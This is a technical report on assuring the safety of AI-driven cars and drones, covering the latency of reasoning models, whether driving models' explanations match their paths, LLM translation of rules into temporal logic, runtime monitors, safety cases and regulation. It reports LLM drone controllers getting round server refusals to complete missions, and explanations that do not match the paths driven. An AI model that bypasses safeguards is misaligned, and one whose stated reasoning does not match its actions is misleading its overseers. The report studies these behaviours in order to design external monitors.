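| Model | Delay | Distance before braking | Total distance to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo-R1 design without reasoning | 29 ms | 0.4 m | 19.2 m |
| Alpamayo-R1 with reasoning | 99 ms | 1.5 m | 20.2 m |
| Alpamayo 2 Edge | 160–190 ms | 2.4–2.9 m | 21.2–21.6 m |
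| Slowest model used with DroneServer | 3.1 s | 46.5 m | 65.3 m |

The Alpamayo-R1 figures come from a powerful workstation graphics card and an explanation of only 40 tokens. At the same generation speed, 400 tokens would take 0.7 seconds, during which the vehicle would travel 10.5 m. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) also identifies reasoning as the main cause of delay, followed by generating the path.

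Alpamayo 2 Edge, a later model with two billion parameters, runs on a computer designed for cars. According to NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026), it writes an explanation only when one is needed, which saves computation during routine driving. But the car's safety distance has to allow for the slowest case, which may well be a difficult scene where the model writes an explanation.

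### Whether the reasons match the path

An explanation is useful for safety only if it is true and the car acts on it. Training a model to give better explanations can make the car follow them less closely. In Alpamayo-R1, rewarding only the quality of the explanations raised their average rating from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5 but lowered the score for agreement between explanation and path from 0.62 to 0.53. With a separate reward for agreement, that agreement score rose to 0.85.

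Later tests by outside researchers were less favourable. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) selected scenes in which a model's explanation included a move left or right, and checked which side its path ended on.

| Model and test scenes | Scenes | Path ended on the stated side |
|---|---|---|
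| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 202 | 187 (93%) |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 74 | 66 (89%) |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 155 | 71 (46%) |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 121 | 59 (49%) |

For the two Alpamayo models, the announced direction predicted the side on which the path ended about as well as a coin toss. This probably exaggerates the problem, because the road may bend. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) describes a case in which Alpamayo 1.5 announced a small move to the left. Its path ended 6.6 m to the right of the car's original heading, but the lane curved right, and the car had moved left within the lane.

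Yu and colleagues therefore compared explanations with paths by hand, using video and maps. They judged 50 of 150 explanations from Alpamayo 1.5 unreliable, mostly because the explanation cited something that was not there, such as a car ahead that was actually in the next lane. Explanations were reliable in 61 of 75 cases for staying in lane, but in only 16 of 42 for changing lanes. In 26 of the 100 cases with reliable explanations, the path contradicted or failed to carry out the stated manoeuvre.

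Agreement also doesn't show that the explanation caused the path. Manalu and colleagues changed the explanation before the model computed its path. AutoVLA's paths nearly always agree with its unedited explanations, but reversing the stated decision moved its path less than deleting the explanation did. The most likely reason for the agreement is that the explanation and the path both follow from the camera images. Alpamayo 1.5 responded more to the explanation's meaning, but even the most effective edit changed its path only 19% as much as blanking out the cameras did.

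Other studies disagree about whether that model's reasoning affects its driving. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) found that contradictory instructions in the explanation, such as braking hard and accelerating, led to nearly the same path, and calls the reasoning "functionally decorative". Yu and colleagues cite another study, *VLADriveBench*, which found that Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning does shape its actions. The studies used different scenes and edits, so the extent of the reasoning's influence is unclear, but none gives an engineer grounds to rely on the text for a safety limit.

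### What checks the path

A monitor can check a path without using the model's explanation. Suppose the car is again 25 m from the obstacle at 15 m/s, too close to keep that speed for another half second. The model's explanation is "slow down for the stopped vehicle", but its path keeps the car at 15 m/s. The monitor rejects the path and the car brakes, as would also happen if the explanation were "the road is clear". The monitor does need its own measurement of the obstacle, for example from the lidar detector.

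*Commit2Drive* (2026) reviews recent attempts to make driving models act in line with what they write. It finds that these methods measure this agreement or encourage it through training, but guaranteed limits still depend mainly on rule-based programs and shields outside the model.

The explanation may still help identify unsafe paths. In the study by Yu and colleagues, 7 of the 26 paths that did not match a reliable explanation were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that did. Their monitor gives another language model the explanation, the path and the lane geometry, and asks whether the path matches the explanation. The best version flagged seven of the nine unsafe paths, but also 18 of the 91 safe ones. The other two unsafe paths matched their explanations, so even a perfect check for mismatches would have missed them.

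Speed is also a problem. One version took 3.75 seconds for a typical check, during which the car would travel 56 m. A model that outputs only probabilities for a fixed list of answers took about 0.1 seconds and caught the same seven unsafe paths, but it also flagged 38 safe ones. With so many false alarms, this monitor should not trigger full braking, but it could save scenes for later review. Yu and colleagues did not test whether acting on the alarms would make driving safer.

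Explanations might be easier to check in a stricter form. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, examines what form a driving model's intermediate reasoning should take so that software can execute and evaluate it. A program can directly check a path against "stop 2 m before the crossing", whereas "proceed with caution" could describe almost any path.

### Rare situations and unforeseen requests

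The best argument for using a language model is that nobody can write a rule for every situation. NVIDIA argues that the hardest problems for a self-driving car are rare, complex situations that developers cannot easily anticipate or train for. For example, a car may have to recognize that a line of barriers closes half its lane, or that two pedestrians are about to clear the road. A language model has learned about many such situations from text and images unrelated to driving. The larger improvement on difficult scenes fits this argument, although a 12 cm reduction in average path error is modest.

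The drone trials show the same advantage more clearly. A script without a language model passed all eight missions that it flew on ArduPilot, faster than the models and with exact timing. Ramos Silva and Burke consider a script the better controller for a task that is fixed in advance. But their script did not fly the hospital mission, where the models had to look up the destination because the request did not include it. In 22 of the 27 routine trials where the server refused a command, the models found another way and completed the mission. Once, a real drone would not take off because its motors were already armed, and the model got it into the air with a different command. Finding a way around a refusal is useful in an assistant, but it is also a good reason to put the safety limits where the model cannot bypass them.

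KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) presents a driving network that uses a single front camera and writes no explanations. It has 68 million parameters, less than a hundredth of the size of Alpamayo 1.5. KE:SAI trained it on about 1,800 hours of public driving data, compared with 80,000 hours for Alpamayo 1, yet it scored higher than Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in NVIDIA's own simulator. This weakens the claim that a car needs to reason in words to drive well in general, but it is weaker evidence about events so rare that a benchmark may not contain them. The comparison also does not include Alpamayo 2 Super, a 34-billion-parameter model that NVIDIA's *Alpamayo2 Super* (2026) dates to August 2026.

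Large fleets will encounter more of these rare events than any benchmark includes. The ride-hailing company Bolt has chosen Alpamayo software for at least 25,000 robotaxis in Europe, according to *Lucid's 25,000 Bolt robotaxis will run on Nvidia's self-driving software* (Lambert, 2026). The project is due to begin with data collection in Madrid in 2027.

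## Using a language model to write rules and judge scenes

A language model can also help without commanding the vehicle. Before a journey, it can translate a traffic law, a manual or an operator's instruction into temporal logic for a verifier or monitor to use. During the journey, it can assess the scene and raise an alarm if something seems wrong. Mistranslating a rule is usually more dangerous than misjudging a scene, because engineers may then correctly prove properties of a formula that doesn't express the intended safety requirement.

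### Two readings of one instruction

Suppose the owner of a delivery robot wants it to "stop when a person is near". Two formulas seem to fit:

- G(near → X stopped)
- G(near → F stopped)

The arrow means "if ... then", X means "at the next step" and, as before, G means "always" and F means "eventually". With X, the robot must be stationary one step after any moment when a person is near, whereas with F it only has to stop at some later time. Both readings are plausible. Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, list both immediate and delayed reactions in their library of common robot requirements.

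The table shows a robot that drives past a person and then parks at its charger.

| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person near | no | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Robot | moving | moving | moving | moving | moving | moving | stopped |

This run violates the formula with X at the first opportunity, but it satisfies the formula with F because the robot stops at 6 s. The formula with F would let the robot drive close to people all day as long as it stopped in the evening. A third reading, G(near → X G stopped), would keep the robot stopped permanently after it first came near a person.

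A theorem prover can check a plan against any of these formulas, but it cannot check whether a formula matches the owner's intention, because the intention is not a mathematical object. Researchers who measure translation accuracy instead compare the model's formula with a reference formula. Outside a benchmark there is no reference formula, because anyone who had one would not need the translation.

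### How often models translate correctly

Schön and colleagues counted a translation as correct only if it allowed exactly the same runs as the reference. They used three sets of English instructions. The first tells a robot to visit places, move objects or take photos. The second contains nested conditions, such as "after passing this street, avoid the car park until you reach that house". The third contains commands for a mine rover, all built from eleven kinds of request.

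| Translator | Robot tasks | Nested conditions | Mine rover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.0% | 74.0% | 97.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.5% | 73.3% | 96.2% |
| Schön and colleagues' own translator | 80.0% | 66.3% | 95.4% |
| Best small language model, trained for the task | 80.1% | 52.2% | 83.6% |
| Best small language model, untrained | 57.5% | 38.0% | 33.7% |

Even Claude Opus 5.5 mistranslated about one in four nested conditions. The mine rover's results are much better, probably because its operators can make only a narrow range of requests. An engineer who wants reliable translation should therefore restrict what people can request.

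Schön and colleagues' own translator is small enough to run on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. For the robot and rover commands, it answers fixed questions, such as whether the robot must avoid a place, and a simple program assembles the formula from the answers. All its formulas are grammatically valid, but a fifth of those for the robot tasks don't match the meaning of the command.

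The gap is wider for real engineering documents. *NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) describes a system trained on more than 200,000 requirements from aerospace, robotics and other fields. The system rejects formulas that no run could satisfy and formulas that every run satisfies, since neither can be a useful requirement. About 86% of its formulas passed these checks, but only 28% matched the reference, so about two in three of those that passed had a different meaning. The system builds on an older and fairly small language model. Current models would probably do better, but the checks still could not detect a plausible formula with the wrong meaning.

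*Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) points out that translators scored almost perfectly on older benchmarks because those benchmarks tested only the logic. They did not test whether a translator could connect a term such as "near" to the right thing in a new environment.

### Traffic law

*Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, on writing legal rules in the logic language Prolog. It used 20 rules that German courts have derived about the solid white line road marking. The model got 12 rules right when it had 19 worked examples to imitate. It got 15 right when the prompt instead told it to identify who may do what, describe the scene, write the logic and explain the result. With only 20 rules, that difference could easily be luck.

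One translation mistakenly turned "or" into "and" in a rule about lanes for traffic going straight ahead or turning left. Another rule forbids drivers to begin overtaking where the lane is so narrow that they would have to cross the line, and no method captured the connection between the narrow lane and the ban. Prolog has no built-in operators for time, so the model tended to turn rules like "stop until the light turns green" into permanent prohibitions.

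TR2MTL, an earlier system now mainly of historical interest, used GPT-4 in 2024 to translate German and international traffic rules into temporal logic. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025) gives its accuracy as 72.91%. This is similar to the later system's score, but the two systems translated different rules, so the scores don't show how much progress has been made.

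### Catching a wrong translation

One aid is *back-translation*, which turns the formula back into ordinary language so that its author can compare the two. Quansah and Bonnah's system has a fixed program that would translate the formula with F as "always, if near, then eventually stopped", and the author could see the problem from the word "eventually". A neural network then writes a smoother explanation in the terms of the field. Human reviewers found these explanations accurate, but the smoother wording could omit "eventually".

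Software can carry out a similar check by itself. To get varied training sentences, Schön and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 reword sentences whose formulas they already knew. A separate call to the same model, given only the new wording, translated it into logic. They kept the new sentence if its formula was equivalent to the original, as it was for 7,488 of 7,780 sentences. A model can make the same mistake when rewording and when translating, so a match is weaker evidence of a correct rewording than it seems.

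Short example runs, or *test traces*, let people judge a formula without reading logic. An engineer could ask a model for several translations of a rule and have a program search for a run that satisfies one but breaks another. For the delivery robot, the program might find the run in the table above. The owner then only has to say whether the robot may drive past the person and park three seconds later. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* supplies sample traces with its formulas for this kind of check.

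Experts still need to review what the model writes. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that models should assist with specifications but never be the authority on them. They want engineers to check that every generated specification is consistent, satisfiable, traceable to a requirement, and compatible with the system's observed behaviour. This review is practical for hard limits, which are usually short and rarely change, but much less so for instructions that arrive during operation. A fixed safety envelope should therefore apply whatever the translator produces, so that a mistranslated delivery instruction wastes a trip at worst.

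### VASO: checking a robot's skills

Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) used a language model in *VASO* to write reusable skills, such as driving to a place or flying in a square, for a ground robot and a PX4 quadcopter. Each skill has a rule in temporal logic, a template for plans, and code that connects the terms in the rule to sensor readings and commands. Engineers fix the overall safety rules in advance. One of them, an immediate version of the earlier example, requires the robot to stop at the next step if it observes a person.

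A model checker, a program that explores every run of a model, first tests whether the skill's rule conflicts with the safety rules. In one case, the language model had written that the robot should move forward if it saw no obstacle or if it saw a person. The checker found the conflict, and the language model rewrote the rule. A second language model then writes plans from the skill, and the checker tests them against all the rules. If a plan fails, the checker returns a counterexample, which the first language model uses to improve the skill.

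This caught some mistakes that are easy to miss. A drone had to stay below 10 m, but its plan was to climb at 1 m/s for ten seconds. The revised plan halved the climbing speed. The ground robot's plan stopped it permanently once it saw a person, which satisfied the safety rule but broke another rule that required it to move again when the way was clear.

Yang and colleagues tested the refined skills on 11 rules and 400 plans, and the planner followed a rule 97.2% of the time. They used two small, older models, so better ones might exceed this. The checker examines each plan, so an operator can refuse the ones that fail.

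The code that connects words to measurements is a more serious weakness, because a language model writes it and nobody proves it correct. Yang and colleagues give an example with a speed limit of 1 m/s. A drone moves at 0.8 m/s north, 0.6 m/s east and 0.5 m/s vertically. If the code leaves out the vertical part, it computes exactly 1 m/s and the plan passes, although the true speed is 1.12 m/s. The altitude code printed in the paper seems to have a similar fault. It adds up downward velocities, so a climb would count as negative altitude and meet any maximum altitude limit. The checker did catch the climb to 10 m, so the researchers presumably ran a different version of the code.

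Yang and colleagues found that such faults were rare, and that replacing hand-written code with the model's code lowered compliance by less than 1%. But a hard limit can't depend on code that is only usually right, so engineers need to write or verify these few lines themselves. Even then, the rule about people covers only the people the robot's object detector finds.

### Drafting test scenarios

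Mistakes matter less when the formula describes a test. Zeng and colleagues use language models to draft traffic situations in signal temporal logic, then run each draft through a program that checks its structure. For example, the program would reject a draft that requires the tested car to keep clear of an attacking car from the start, because the tested car would have to react before it could notice the attack.

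Zeng and colleagues had six language models draft 698 scenarios, and the program rejected 111 of the first drafts. The rejected drafts gave three valid scenarios when run unchanged and 15 after the models repaired them. In total, 152 of the 698 attempts were valid. In 408 of the failures, the solver could not satisfy a rule about staying on the road. These drafts were structurally correct, but they typically made the scenario impossible by confining a crossing or turning car to the road of the car it was meant to threaten.

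One of the models produced valid scenarios for 11 of 16 common crash types after repeated attempts. Separate programs checked the results, so a bad draft only wasted computing time. Drafting scenarios seems a much better use of a model that is often wrong than writing the safety limit.

### Judging a scene while the car drives

Some hazards are familiar objects in unfamiliar places. A lorry may carry traffic lights as cargo, or a fire hose may lie across the road. A car can recognise the object and still respond wrongly. The statistical perception monitors described earlier may not raise an alarm, because the detector has made no mistake.

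*Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) tests a monitor based on a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text. The model receives a video with the ending removed and selects whether the car should continue, slow down, stop or wait. The monitor then compares this answer with what the car did. In 235 computer-generated clips, it detected 85 of 110 wrong responses and raised 15 false alarms in the 125 clips where the car responded correctly. When the model assessed each clip in a single step, it detected 59 wrong responses and raised nine false alarms.

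In a version that used hand-marked decision times, the monitor caught 65 of 70 needless reactions, such as braking for a stop sign printed on a billboard, but only 19 of 40 cases in which the car ignored a real hazard. This version had a median delay of 46.9 seconds on a data-centre processor. A car at 15 m/s travels about 700 m in that time, so the monitor could review recordings but could not protect a moving car.

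Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, reduced the time for one check from about 25 seconds to half a second, mainly by storing the model's weights in fewer bits and speeding up part of the computation. Their monitor would run once or twice a second and hand over to a fail-safe system if it detected a hazard. If it checks once a second and a hazard appears just after a check, the alarm can take up to 1.5 seconds. A car moving at 15 m/s would then travel 41.25 m from when the hazard appears to when it stops, compared with 18.75 m if it braked at once.

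Compression can also make the model much worse. With one method, NF4, the model worked reasonably well on still images but found only 10.6% of the anomalies in video. This happened without any change to the model's architecture, so engineers need to repeat the tests on the exact version that will run in the car.

*Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) describes a monitor for ships that checks a camera image every one or two seconds and flags any that is too different from its earlier data. The ship then carries out a fallback manoeuvre until a person takes over. In a small test with artificial hazards, the monitor detected all of them and flagged about 4% of ordinary images. At one image a second, that would be about 144 false alarms an hour. Requiring three alarms in a row would remove most of them if the errors were independent, but successive images look alike, so one false alarm will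 probably be followed by another.

Simple rules are even faster, but they capture less meaning. Yu and colleagues compared monitors that check whether a driving model's path matches its explanation. The one with fixed rules took about two milliseconds but was the worst at finding mismatches.

### Letting the model add caution only

These detection rates are far too low for a hard limit, but a model with such rates can still be useful if it can only make the car more cautious. Let U be the set of commands that a proved control rule permits in the car's present state. The proof requires every command to come from U. If the model can only remove commands from U and must leave at least one, the car's command still comes from U, and the proof holds whatever the model outputs.

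Suppose the car in the running example is 40 m from the obstacle, is moving at 15 m/s, and makes a decision every half second. The rule permits anything from full braking to full acceleration. If the model detects something odd, it can forbid acceleration or require gentle braking, and the car will still be within its limit.

At 25 m, the rule no longer allows the car to hold its speed. If the model could lift this restriction after classifying the obstacle as an empty plastic bag, it would sometimes prevent a needless stop, but when it was wrong, the car could hit the obstacle at 15 m/s. The limit would then be only as reliable as the model, and Adejumo and colleagues' monitor missed 21 of 40 ignored hazards. Their monitor is best at detecting needless braking, but correcting that during a drive would mean relaxing a restriction. Engineers can still use those alarms afterwards to improve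 the driving software.

Adding caution is harmless only if the cautious action is itself safe. Suppose the obstacle ahead requires braking of at least 0.5 m/s², and a rule that protects a vehicle following closely allows at most 1 m/s². If the model then calls for full braking, that command is outside U, the set of permitted commands. The more cautious action therefore has to be chosen from the commands in U.

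Constant alarms are also a problem. A car that always drives very slowly may stay within its proved limit, but it delays traffic, and its owner will soon switch the monitor off. Someone could also deliberately stop the car by showing it a picture that triggers an alarm. As with the statistical perception monitors, an alarm should therefore slow the car instead of stopping it.

A late or missing alarm does not affect the proof, because the proof never relied on one. But if engineers allow a higher speed because they expect the model to spot hazards, the guarantee depends partly on the model, even though the model never relaxes a limit itself.

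The same reasoning applies when a car has several proved rules. Before an icy bridge, a model could switch the car from the rule for dry roads to the rule for ice, as long as the car still has enough room to stop on ice. To switch back, the car needs a measurement of grip that the proof covers, and the model's classification of the road as dry is not enough.

A model could also choose between fallbacks, such as stopping in the lane or on the hard shoulder. A trusted monitor removes any option that is unsafe from the car's current state, and the model picks from the rest. For example, the model might avoid the hard shoulder because it recognises a repair crew there. If the model doesn't answer in time, the car uses a default fallback. The proof that a fallback is safe assumes that the car completes it, so before the model can switch to another, the monitor must check that the new one is safe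 from the state the car is in by then.

### Duties without a formula

Some duties have no agreed formula, so a better translator would not help with them. Zin and colleagues note that lawmakers deliberately use terms such as "due care" and "reasonable distance" to leave room for interpretation. GPT-4.1 often turned a safe distance into a named condition with no number. RSS supplies a number, but a driver who keeps the RSS distance may still fail to take due care.

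Other rules depend on what people think. Under one of the German rules, a pedestrian who crosses a road with a solid white line may trust that no vehicle is coming from the left in the oncoming lane. All three translation methods got this rule wrong. No sensor measures trust, and the rule makes sense only as part of a judgment about who was to blame.

Intent is just as hard to measure, so a hard constraint must bound movement instead. Suppose a person stands 3 m from a car's path and the bound on walking speed is 2 m/s. The person could be in the path after 1.5 seconds. A car 40 m away at 15 m/s covers only 22.5 m in that time, so the person could get there first. The hard rule therefore requires the car to remain able to stop, whether the person is about to cross or waiting for a bus. A language model may be good at telling the difference. If it predicts that the person will cross, it can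 slow the car early, but a prediction that the person will wait does not relax the rule.

Courtesy makes an even poorer hard constraint, because it requires drivers to yield sometimes and go first at other times. If a rule said that a car must always let others go first, two such cars would wait for each other at a narrow bridge. The rule could also make a car brake for a merging driver when another car is close behind. Engineers can instead treat courtesy as a preference that the planner weighs against other preferences after the hard limits have removed the unsafe commands. If the model misjudges who should go first at the bridge, the result is then a short delay.

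## Judging whether the whole system is safe enough

A proved control rule, a lidar detector with a known range and a record of safe test drives are separate pieces of evidence, and someone has to decide whether together they justify putting the car on the road. Developers usually set out the reasoning in a *safety case*. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes this as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to bring to market.

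A safety case starts with one claim about the whole system and divides it into smaller claims until each rests on evidence a reviewer can examine. For the car in the running example, the top claim might be that it will not hit a stationary obstacle on a dry road at up to 15 m/s. Three smaller claims support it: the control rule keeps the car within the limit if its assumptions hold, the software carries out the rule, and the assumptions do hold. The proof establishes the first claim, and generating the monitor from the proof provides most of the support for the second, but showing that the assumptions hold takes most of the work.

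### Giving every assumption a check

The table shows how an engineer might deal with the car's assumptions.

| Assumption | Evidence before release | Check while driving | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured distance is at most 1 m too long | Tests against surveyed distances | Compare lidar and camera | Use the shorter distance and slow down |
| Brakes deliver at least 6 m/s² | Tests with worn pads and a full load | Compare measured with commanded braking | Assume 4 m/s² from then on |
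| The monitor decides at least every half second | Worst-case timing analysis | Timer | Brake |
| The obstacle stays where it is | Choice of roads | Track its speed | Use the rule for moving cars |
| The lidar detects every relevant obstacle | Proof for the detector, tests in clear weather | Measure the lidar's range | Lower the speed limit |

The allowances add up. At 15 m/s, the monitor takes over at 29.1 m if everything is exact. Allowing for an error of up to 1 m in the distance raises this to 30.1 m, and also allowing for brakes that may deliver only 4 m/s² raises it to 40.8 m.

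A reviewer should look hardest for assumptions that have no row at all, such as the assumption that nobody is following closely.

People can write a safety case without thinking critically about it. In 2006, an RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer had recently finished a safety case for that type of aircraft. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the safety case was full of errors and left many hazards open, and concluded that the people involved had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

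### How much testing can show

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial. The chance that it passes n independent trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. If this is below 5%, a clean record would be surprising, so engineers can rule out that value of p with 95% confidence. The largest value they cannot rule out is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For DroneServer's 62 correct refusals, this gives about 4.7%, or one bad command let through in every 21. That figure is optimistic, because all 62 commands came from the same mission with the same distant target, so the trials were hardly independent.

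When n is large, the bound is close to 3/n. This makes it easy to work out how much failure-free operation a claim needs.

| Claim: at most one failure in | Failure-free hours needed | Time for 1,000 vehicles running non-stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 3 hours |
| 1 million hours | 3 million | 4 months |
| 1 billion hours | 3 billion | 340 years |

The last row is the level aviation expects for catastrophic failures. A single failure during the test would raise the required testing to about 4.7 billion hours. If the engineers then changed the software to fix the fault, they would, strictly speaking, have a new system and have to start the test again.

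Road deaths are also too rare to measure quickly. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than that of American drivers.

Dividing the system into parts seems to solve the problem. Suppose a network gives a dangerous command once every 1,000 hours, and the monitor misses one such command in a million. If the failures are independent, a dangerous command gets through once every billion hours. Showing the network's rate takes about 3,000 hours without a dangerous command, and showing the monitor's rate takes three million dangerous commands without a miss, which is feasible in simulation.

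The difficulty is that dangerous commands and monitor failures may not be independent. Suppose a dangerous command occurs every 1,000 hours. If, in just one case in 10,000, a fault in a shared sensor both causes the command and prevents the monitor from detecting it, a dangerous command gets through every ten million hours, which is a hundred times too often. Simulated emergencies include this fault only if somebody thought of it. To rule it out by observation, engineers would have to collect three million dangerous commands from real driving, which would take three billion hours at the same rate.

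Testing the parts separately avoids an enormous test of the whole system only if there is another reason to believe that the parts fail independently. Separate sensors and a dependency graph like the one in Synergistic Simplex can provide part of that reason. A proof of the control rule also helps, because the rule then needs no testing and the test hours can go towards the brakes, the sensors and the weather.

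### What aviation regulators accept

Aviation grades each function by the worst result of its failure. Development assurance level A is for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, and level D is for those whose failure would have only minor effects. Collins Aerospace's cruising-altitude network is at level D.

ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), is the published standard closest to the runtime designs in earlier sections. It covers unmanned aircraft that contain a "complex function", which may be a neural network or any other part developed outside normal aviation practice. The standard pairs this function with a monitor and a fallback (the *recovery function*).

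F3269 separates the limit from the point at which the monitor acts. In the running example, the limit is zero distance to the obstacle, and the monitor acts at 29.1 m. Crossing the limit counts as a failure of the whole design. An *input manager* must also check untrusted data before the monitor uses them, for example by comparing them with known patterns of motion. If the measured distance to a stationary obstacle grew by 20 m while the car drove towards it, this check should reject the reading. The design protects the aircraft only when the monitor can detect the problem and the recovery function can still solve it.

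The monitor, the switch and the recovery function must all meet the assurance level set by a safety assessment, while the complex function does not need the usual certification evidence. Developers can upgrade the complex function later with little change to the approval. ASTM still lists the 2021 edition of the standard as active and expects it to help with functions that have been hard to certify, but developers still have to convince the regulator.

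European guidance is further along than binding rules. In June 2026, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on AI and invited comments until 12 August. The draft extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and operations with no human present. Ramos Silva and Burke report that the draft treats a large general-purpose language model as an off-the-shelf component, because users cannot control how the developer designed it. It allows such a model only up to level D, and only where the model can contribute to a slight degradation at worst.

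A drone operator could therefore use a language model to choose destinations, but could not base any safety claim on it. Those claims would have to depend on an assured monitor and an assured means of stopping, which DroneServer does not yet have. The draft describes a similar arrangement for its highest level of automation, in which a separate system monitors the AI, overrides it when necessary and alerts the operator. This system must be independent of the AI in function and technology, which addresses the problem of shared faults.

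EASA says its Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, published in November 2025, responds to the EU's AI Act by proposing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that a second proposal will connect these specifications to existing aviation rules, so the framework is not yet complete. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists questions a regulator might ask an applicant, including what the system should not be used for, whether the tests cover abnormal conditions, and how the operator will notice if performance declines. EASA adds that merely placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

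After a first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, SAE International and EUROCAE planned to publish their joint standard for machine learning, ED-324/ARP6983, in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. The first issue covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and stay fixed in service. Developers may not use it for functions that a hazard analysis puts above level C.

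American and European regulators also disagree about what counts as good evidence. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA finds the draft too focused on the development process and wants evidence about the trained network itself, such as how much its output changes when an input changes slightly. A neural network verifier can prove a bound on that change, at least for a small network. EASA was mainly worried in 2025 about whether the standard would arrive in time for its own rulemaking. It also said it would initially accept no learned component at levels A or B.

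Two reports from 2026 show that the FAA still has much work to do on certifying AI. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* reviews methods including runtime assurance and recommends developing new standards and certification processes for AI. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) outlines a safety argument for a hypothetical level A network that uses camera images to help align an aircraft with the runway after touchdown.

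Paul and colleagues' argument has three parts. *Intent* means that the requirements describe what people need, *correctness* means that the product meets the requirements, and *innocuity* means that anything else in the product does no unacceptable harm. Innocuity is a more realistic goal than showing that software does "nothing else", because nobody can show that for a neural network. A monitor that limits the network's output would be one way to support a claim of innocuity. Paul and colleagues say that the approach needs more work before it is practical, and their report is not FAA policy.

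At the end of 2026, developers had no agreed route to approval for a network whose failure could by itself be catastrophic. A network behind an assured monitor is more likely to be approved, because the safety assessment can place the most demanding requirements on the monitor.

### Standards for road vehicles

Car makers have long used ISO 26262, a standard for hazards that arise when something breaks. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards from systems that work as designed, such as a camera that cannot distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky. The standard sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers redesign the system to deal with known hazards, and they search for unknown ones through analysis, simulation and driving.

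ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds guidance for AI in road vehicles across the AI system's whole life cycle. SAE International's *Verification and Validation of AI/ML-Based Systems in Ground Vehicles* (2026) covers only checking the system during development and contains no mandatory requirements.

UL 4600, first published in 2020, is a standard for the safety case of an autonomous product. Developers who follow it consider long lists of possible hazards and define *safety performance indicators*, measurements that would show a claim in the safety case to be false, but the standard does not prescribe a number of test miles. Suppose a company claims that braking deceleration falls below 6 m/s² in at most one of every 100,000 hard stops. The company can count these cases across its fleet, and it has to revise the argument if there are too many. This count tests the assumption better than a crash count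 does, because weak braking shows up long before it injures anyone.

The same approach is now part of international regulation. On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted two sets of rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). One is a Global Technical Regulation. The other is a UN Regulation, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists as number 185. The UN Regulation covers passenger vehicles, goods vehicles and some light vehicles.

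According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the proposed Global Technical Regulation would require manufacturers to run a safety management system, test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, write a safety case, monitor vehicles after sale, and report problems. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that Japan's representative explained in March that the drafts rely more on these measures than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

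The approach suits a technology whose dangerous situations nobody can list in advance, since a manufacturer could train a car to pass any fixed test. But without a common numerical threshold, two authorities may reach different conclusions about the same car. Each authority also needs staff who can find the weak step in a very long argument. The FIA, a motoring federation, supports the rules, but in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) it calls them a beginning and not "the definitive validation of this technology".

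### What cars in service rely on

Mobileye uses RSS as the safety framework for its driving software, so the published distance formula limits what its planner may do. For perception, the company uses a statistical argument. In their 2017 paper on RSS, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggested that if several sensing systems make nearly independent errors, about 100,000 test examples for each could replace the billion that a single system would need. This reduction depends entirely on that independence. Mobileye therefore develops one perception system that uses only cameras and another that uses radar and lidar, although heavy rain could still affect all three types of sensor at once.

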